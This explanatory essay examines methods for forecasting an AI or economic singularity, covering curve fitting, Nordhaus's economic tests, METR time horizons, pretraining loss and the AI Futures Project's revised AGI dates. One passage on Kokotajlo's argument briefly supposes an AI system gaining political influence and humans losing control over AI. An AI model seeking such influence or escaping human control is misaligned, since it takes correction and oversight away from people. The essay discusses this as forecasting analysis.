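A forecaster is comparing three curves that all start at 1 and at first grow by 1 per cent a year. They are the hyperbola from the regression example, an exponential, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4. The forecaster initially gives them probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, respectively. The readings, which have errors of about 5 per cent, are 1.40 in year 30 and 1.90 in year 50.

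| | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Value predicted for year 30 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Probability after a reading of 1.40 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| Value predicted for year 50 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| Probability after a reading of 1.90 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

In year 30 the likelihoods are 0.92, 0.77 and 0.58, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.184, 0.383 and 0.173, which add up to 0.741. The hyperbola's new probability is 0.184/0.741, or 25 per cent, only slightly higher than the 20 per cent it started with. In year 50 the reading is one standard error below the hyperbola but nearly three above the exponential, and the hyperbola becomes clearly the most probable curve.

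That result depends on treating the exponential's growth rate as known. Suppose the forecaster had split the exponential's 50 per cent probability equally between growth of 1 per cent and 1.2 per cent a year. The faster exponential predicts 1.43 and 1.82, which fits the two readings slightly better than the hyperbola does. After year 50, the hyperbola would have a probability of 40 per cent instead of 94 per cent. Because that is below one half, the forecast would have no median date for a singularity.

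Another 20 years of measurement would largely settle whether the growth is exponential or hyperbolic. If the reading in year 70 were 3.2, the three readings would be nearly 700 times less likely under the best-fitting exponential that starts at 1, which grows by 1.5 per cent a year, than under the hyperbola.

Present AI data resemble the early stage of this example. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and all four fit the past about equally well. For the date when AI would manage tasks that take a person 125 years, the exponential gave an average of July 2032 and a faster-growing curve gave December 2029. It also fitted a curve with a critical time, but the data hardly changed the probabilities for its date. The hyperbola proposed in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*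 fit worse than an exponential, with a total error of 0.141 against the 0.107 that a reader found by fitting an exponential with the same method.

A long record can show that a quantity is accelerating before it shows what form the acceleration takes. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) compared a constant rate of warming with two accelerating curves, using 672 monthly readings from 1970 to 2025. In one of its five datasets, the standard scores for comparing such fits correspond to odds of very roughly 100 million to one in favour of acceleration, but only 60 to one in favour of one accelerating curve over the other. Both figures are probably too high, because unusually warm months tend to follow one another. Neither accelerating curve has a critical time, so even very strong evidence of acceleration need not imply one.

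### What repetition cannot repair

More readings reduce random error, but they can't correct an error that all the readings share. If every value of 1/y in the regression example were 0.1 too high, the line would reach zero in year 110 instead of year 100. After 90 readings the standard error would be 1.2 years, so the estimate would be about eight standard errors from the true date. If every value of y were 30 per cent too high, however, the date would not change, because every value of 1/y would shrink by the same proportion and the line would still reach zero in year 100.

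METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses one possible proportional bias like this. A correction to the statistical model might reduce the estimated task lengths for leading AI systems by about 30 per cent, although METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 30 per cent reduction would delay every forecast on an exponential trend by about two months, and a 60 per cent reduction by nearly six. A bias that changed over time would be worse, since it could make steady growth look like acceleration.

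Comparing different measures can expose a bias. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the slope that indicates runaway growth from two separate families of tests and checking that the answers agree. But agreement is weak evidence if both measures tend to have the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate cost over time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one method's forecast was too optimistic, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

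When the process being measured changes, even accurate old readings become misleading. The 1960 population forecast failed this way when families became smaller. La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps, may be another case. It accelerated strongly for two years and then stabilised, and Sornette and colleagues could not determine whether it had been heading for a stable speed all along or whether its sliding surface had changed after 1988.

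Once a change has happened, a forecaster can discard the older data, but having fewer readings increases the error. In the regression example, using only the last 30 of 60 readings raises it from 2.7 years to 5.8. It also takes time to be sure that a change has occurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines fit these three best, with the steeper line for models trained to reason at length before answering, but several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The choice between these fits affects the estimated date, because a switch from one steady pace to a faster one has no critical time.

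Bayes' rule also cannot find a curve that is missing from the list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if every candidate is wrong, they pile up on whichever is least wrong. Suppose that y in the Bayesian example really follows

y = exp(e^(t/100) − 1)

This curve also starts at 1 with growth of 1 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of y, as in an example from Ord, so y never becomes infinite. The curve predicts 1.42 in year 30 and 1.91 in year 50, closer to the readings than any curve on the list, but it reaches only 5.6 by year 100.

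If the reading in year 70 fell exactly on this curve, at 2.76, the forecaster with two exponentials on the list would end up 83 per cent confident of steady growth at 1.2 per cent a year and 17 per cent confident of a singularity in year 100. Both curves would miss that reading by more than three standard errors. The forecaster could not tell this from the probabilities, which only compare the curves with each other, and would have to check each curve's prediction against the reading.

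## Economic indicators tracked over time

A theory of how a singularity would come about predicts changes in several parts of the economy, while a fitted curve predicts only one quantity. Forecasters can check for each of these changes long before growth explodes. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, did so for the United States. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth would rise rapidly. He revised the paper in 2017 and published the journal version in 2021.

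### Why substitution matters

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argues that this does not necessarily affect overall growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily producers can replace those inputs with cheap information.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily producers replace labour with computing. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads producers to use 1.25 per cent more computing per worker. The quantity rises by more than the price falls, so computing takes a growing share of total costs. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to the economy.

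Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, then

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

In effective capital, a machine that does twice as much work counts as two. Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of income and effective capital per worker rises tenfold. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, capital's share rises to 51 per cent if the elasticity is 1.25, stays at 40 per cent if it is 1, and falls to 27 per cent if it is 0.8.

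When the elasticity is above 1, α approaches 100 per cent and labour stops holding growth back. The growth rate then becomes

h + s·(Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so with h at 10 per cent the second term doubles every seven years. In a simulation with that value, an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant workforce, growth took about 70 years to go "off the charts". Wages also soared, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

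This model has no critical time because h is constant, so its growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a variant in which production generates data that help to automate more production. If the productivity of capital rises with any positive power of output, output becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus instead dates the singularity to the year when economic growth passes 20 per cent, so his forecast is a threshold date.

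### Six tests and two dates

Nordhaus (2017) derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data.

| What should happen | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
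| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Gains that official statistics miss in computing show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He also looked for a similar effect in consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, overall growth would speed up, though only to the pace of the fastest-improving industries. Since 1929 that share had fallen slightly, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

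Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to estimate dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. Rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80 per cent in 2100, or up to 20 years earlier or later depending on which years he used to estimate the trend. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

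The margin of 20 years is too narrow. A date of 2100 implies that capital's share was about 40 per cent in 2015, and at the slower pace since 1990 it would not reach 80 per cent until about 2215. The date could also be much earlier, because a straight-line projection leaves out the possibility that AI will replace labour faster than in the recent past. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider an extreme scenario in which labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. If it kept falling at that pace, capital's share would pass 80 per cent around 2037.

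Roodman's date of 2047, based on 12,000 years of output, is half a century earlier than Nordhaus's. In an online discussion of the published paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objects that Nordhaus uses fairly little data from a short period and makes strong assumptions about the form of technological change. The commenter still considers slow productivity growth evidence against an early singularity, and thinks Roodman's model should account for it with a delay of at least 20 to 40 years.

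### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats Nordhaus's exercise every month with 12 American indicators. The lab launched it in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

The paper keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of them. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. Capital might accumulate before automation raises output much, but later each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. In Nordhaus's own equation, output per unit of capital (Y/K) keeps rising, so the ratio falls unless statisticians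 count each better machine as more capital.

The lab added output growth, output per hour of labour, real interest rates, energy consumption and electricity generation. It also added two measures for which it traces payments through the supply chain. When someone buys an electronic device, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers and owners, and the rest pays suppliers, who have workers and owners of their own. The lab calculates the share of each dollar that ultimately goes to the owners of capital. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making machines without any human labour.

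To set its thresholds, the lab fits a straight line to each indicator's history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last. It then simulates many alternative histories, refits the line to each one to allow for errors in the estimate, and simulates the years after 2019. These simulations show how the indicator might have moved if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. The lab compares the indicator's actual average over the past year with the simulated averages.

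| Position among the simulated futures | Classification |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or lower | Contradictory evidence |
| Between the 20th and 80th | Neutral |
| 80th to below the 95th | Mild evidence |
| 95th or higher | Strong evidence |

If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would still have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the 80th percentile. Two or three of the 12 would therefore show mild or strong evidence by luck alone.

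An indicator can also pass without accelerating. The lab deliberately compares each indicator with its 2010 level instead of with an extension of its earlier trend, so a rise that continues at the same rate counts as evidence. A capital share that gained half a percentage point every year would be eight points above its 2010 level by 2026, even if AI had no effect on it.

### The reading for July 2026

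On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. None was contradictory.

| Classification | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy consumption; both supply-chain measures |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and other information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth of electricity generation |
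| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of transformation. In May, seven indicators were neutral and three showed mild evidence. Only real interest rates changed category between the launch version and July. The lab described them in the same words both times, so the change may have been small.

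Both strong results are long-running upward trends that began before generative AI. The growth rates that would define an economic singularity are all neutral.

Growth in total energy consumption is close to its historical average, while growth in electricity generation has risen slightly. AI's effect should be small at this stage, because AI chips used so little of the world's electricity in 2025 that a 50% increase in their consumption would add at most 0.15 percentage points to the growth of world demand. The effect is probably larger in the United States, which has many of the data centres.

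The amount of energy a transformation would need is also unclear. The lab expects rapid growth to require much more energy, even if computers become far more efficient. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers, and argues that resource use per unit of output could fall as fast as output rises. If he is right, energy consumption could stay flat throughout the transformation.

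### Other reasons for a rise

Several indicators can rise for reasons unrelated to a singularity. Part of the increase in capital's share of income may come from housing or mismeasurement, as Nordhaus acknowledged. Information equipment's share has only returned to its early-2000s level, which no singularity followed. The recent rise reflects heavy investment in data centres, which shows what companies expect from AI but may not show what it has achieved.

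Real interest rates could rise because investors expect much higher incomes and see less reason to save, but government borrowing can also raise them. In the 2017 version of his paper, Nordhaus says they would instead fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his model, in which capital becomes ever more productive and should earn a higher return.

Productivity is also hard to interpret. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 per cent a year after 2022. It attributes the increase mainly to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) also conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the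 recent pickup probably has older causes. The tracker classes this growth as neutral, probably because its historical record includes similar rates around 2000.

Measurement errors can also hide growth. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate American economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

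### How late the warning would come

Suppose output growth, averaged over a year, typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its normal level. Growth would then have to be about 1.3 points above normal to count as mild evidence and 2.5 points above to count as strong evidence. In the modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. Even half a point would raise the chance of seeing at least mild evidence only from 20 to about 30 per cent.

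In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, about 13 percentage points above normal. The tracker would certainly register that, but the length of the warning depends on how suddenly growth rises. If the extra growth doubled every year, the yearly average would reach the threshold for strong evidence nearly two years before the extra growth reached 13 points. If it doubled every three months, the warning would be only two and a half months, and delays in publishing the figures could use up most of that time.

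In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the economy could give no useful warning. AI progress speeds up growth only after a delay, because companies have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. He imagines AI research accelerating so much during this delay that annual growth goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent "without stopping at 30%".

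He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. An AI system might gain political influence while it is still too expensive to replace many workers. As a precedent, he notes that European empires controlled the oceans and much of the Americas by 1700, well before world economic growth picked up. He accepts that growth could accelerate first.

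The lab chose direct economic measures because a transformation of the economy must eventually appear in them. That is a good reason if the singularity is defined as explosive growth. Kokotajlo's objection still stands if it is defined as the arrival of superintelligence or the loss of human control. Measures that stay on trend are strong evidence that the economy has not yet been transformed, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do a year later.

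More detailed data can reveal changes earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks employment at 25,000 American companies. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew in both groups, by 1.1 and 2.0 per cent respectively. Young workers made up only 7.4 per cent of the total, so the decline hardly shows in the overall figures. The cause of the decline is still disputed. One study the lab cites found a similar decline in junior hiring and attributed it to remote work.

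## AI capability measurements and revised forecasts

Researchers who test AI systems directly can detect a change in AI well before it affects wages or output. Of these tests, forecasters have relied most on METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an AI system should succeed with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtains one. Its engineers wrote 228 software tasks, each with a program that scores the result. Human professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had too little usable data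 and took an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log2 h − log2 t)

Here p is the AI's probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 per cent. If β were 0.7, the AI would succeed 67 per cent of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

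| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the one for Opus 4.6 from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every six months. The pace has increased. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, and it estimates one every 4.3 months for models since 2023.

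Time horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR (2026) reports that the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and that a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, reduced this to 2.3 times. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, an error of 2.3 times shifts a forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time matters more. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would manage tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) in June 2027 if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and in May 2028 if it doubles every seven.

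The meaning of a long horizon is less clear. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Code that passes automatic tests may also be poor. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

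In May 2026 METR added the last point, for Claude Mythos, to its original time horizon plot. The longest tasks in that version take a person about 30 hours, so they can't measure a much longer horizon. In November METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this version. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that require judgement.

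### An S-curve that had already turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Growth had apparently been slowing for five months by then, because the curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's squared error was one-twelfth that of METR's exponential.

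Part of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent miss on a two-hour horizon counts as 12 minutes, which is three times GPT-4's entire horizon. The latest few models therefore almost entirely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors is not fair.

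Later models went far above the curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and o3, released seven weeks before that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours, so the ceiling should be about 4 hours. Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the paper's data, exceeded that ceiling. Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, reached three times the ceiling. Even if its true horizon were half of METR's estimate, it would be well above 4 hours. This is another case of the early bias in S-curve fits, which place the estimated peak close to the date of the forecast.

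Evidence against their second model took a little longer to appear. The model treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, which developers began to train with o1 in September 2024. The first curve had its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the result for Opus 4.6 could not test it. METR's November results count against it, although they come from a different set of tasks.

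Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, though they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They argue that growth can look exponential for years because a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off, and that past data don't guarantee another breakthrough. That is true, but their argument doesn't predict when growth would level off.

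### What a better fit changes

METR's formula assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used data from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

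To test the new curve, they fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted AI's success on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. On average, the curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95 per cent ranges. For the most capable systems, the old and new estimates are nearly the same.

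Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that METR's fitting procedure never uses release dates, so it could not have created the trend. They also calculated a general ability score for each system without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The plot may therefore be a good record of ability even if "time horizon" is the wrong name for what it shows.

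The flat stretch is a reason for caution about date estimates that depend on tasks longer than 30 hours, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that length. At 4.3 months per doubling, going from 30 hours to a working month takes 11 months. If each doubling in that range were twice as hard for AI as before, it would take 21 months, and nobody could have predicted the delay from the existing data.

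### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the loss of 13 language models from GPT-3.5 onwards on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

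Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its newest model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

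This contradicts the assumption in Ge and colleagues' second model that the underlying language models had stopped improving much. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's chart. The result is also the opposite of what one would expect from steady growth in computation, because each further reduction in loss usually requires a larger increase in computation than the last.

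The jump from 0.022 to 0.156 a year may be a one-off gain rather than a lasting sevenfold speedup in AI progress. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow and fast periods should be averaged. Two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one average 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate.

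Loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability among the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent.

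If about half of all progress came from pretraining, and that half sped up sevenfold, total progress would speed up about fourfold. But according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, nor a second index, MCI, shows a break in trend to match the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning kept the indexes rising while pretraining stalled, and pretraining has since taken over.

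The loss record can't provide a singularity date. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so loss must eventually level off however capable AI becomes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the measure's limitations. The two straight lines that describe the record also have no critical time, the finite date at which a curve goes to infinity.

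### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has documented its changes of mind more fully than most forecasters. It forecasts when AI will reach several capability thresholds. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the group's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

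The table shows when Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project, expected AGI to arrive. The entries up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
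| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group gave probabilities for AGI instead of a median. Its members put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

The scenario's title has caused confusion. In April 2025 the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later because they gave substantial probability to much later dates. Several newspapers compared the original most likely year with the revised medians and reported a larger delay than had occurred. The authors replied that they had never been confident of 2027, and conceded that they had not displayed their medians prominently.

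Lifland revised his forecast in July 2025 after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo revised his in August after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible. In December the group released a new model, the AI Futures Model. Its early results had already led Lifland to move his median to 2035. With the new model, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2029 and Lifland expected one in early 2032.

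Forecasts began moving back towards earlier dates in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have settled. On a plain exponential, the shorter doubling time would bring his date forward by about a year and the lower requirement by about six months, which together account for roughly his whole revision.

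### How faster-than-exponential growth affects the date

The group's early models also required an assumption about whether the doubling time would keep shrinking. The table shows how much this assumption can change a forecast. Both columns start from a 12-hour horizon and a doubling time of 4.3 months. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Months, constant doubling time | Months, shrinking doubling time |
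|---|---|---|
| One working month | 16 | 14 |
| One working year | 32 | 23 |
| 125 working years | 62 | 34 |
| Longer than any finite task | never | 43 |

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, so any requirement, however demanding, is met within four years. But that date depends on the rate at which the doubling time shrinks, which nobody can measure well. If the rate were 5 per cent, the horizon would become infinite after 86 months. METR's data fit constant and shrinking doubling times about equally well.

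In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. So they added two methods that do not use time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier, which suggests that by then the result did not depend entirely on the disputed assumption about growth.

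### The November 2026 forecast

Three months later the group moved its dates much further, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, who had unusually broad access to the company, estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

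In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
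| Extend the growing speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Most of the methods depend on evidence from one company in one year, so their agreement supports this forecast less than it seems to.

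Another problem with the last method is that few simulated histories can pass its filter. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The histories that do pass may be unusual in other ways. Adding a requirement for a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predicted dates later.

The forecast depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If AI raised research speed to 1.2 times normal in May and 1.7 times in November, and the gain above normal speed keeps growing exponentially, that gain doubles every 3.3 months and research reaches ten times its normal speed in another year. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, with 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI, corresponds to a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.4. Tenfold speed is six months away at the top of that range and about 12 years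 away at the bottom. A forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should also suspect that the measurement is somewhat too high.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were "updating too quickly" (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR studied the automation of AI research, and its report has no evidence on whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every field. Collecting data outside AI research might take much longer. Tadepalli also thinks that more computation for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration, which would make AI's own share smaller. The group's forecast does not address this second objection, but it partly allows for the first, since it gives AGI before 2028 a probability range centred on 50 per cent while rating a Superhuman AI Researcher as likely by then.

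A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its author still updates, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. The acceleration METR found may therefore be the same one-time gain, arriving later at a different company. Further measurements could distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic's progress should stay at the new pace after a one-time gain but keep accelerating through 2027 if AI is speeding up its own development.

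Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong about 2026. They examined several possible reasons, including its parameter values and structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

### Whether the revisions look like learning

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't expect the next revision to go in a particular direction on average. Anyone who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2030 a probability of 50 per cent, and a report is due that has a 30 per cent chance of raising it to 80. If the report is disappointing, the probability must fall to 37, because

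0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 37 ≈ 50

The next revision is more likely to be downwards, but a small probable fall balances a large improbable rise.

This rule applies to probabilities, and medians behave slightly differently. Each year that passes without AGI removes the earliest dates from the distribution, which moves the median later, typically by up to a year, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2027 to the end of 2030, so most of that change reflected new evidence or judgements.

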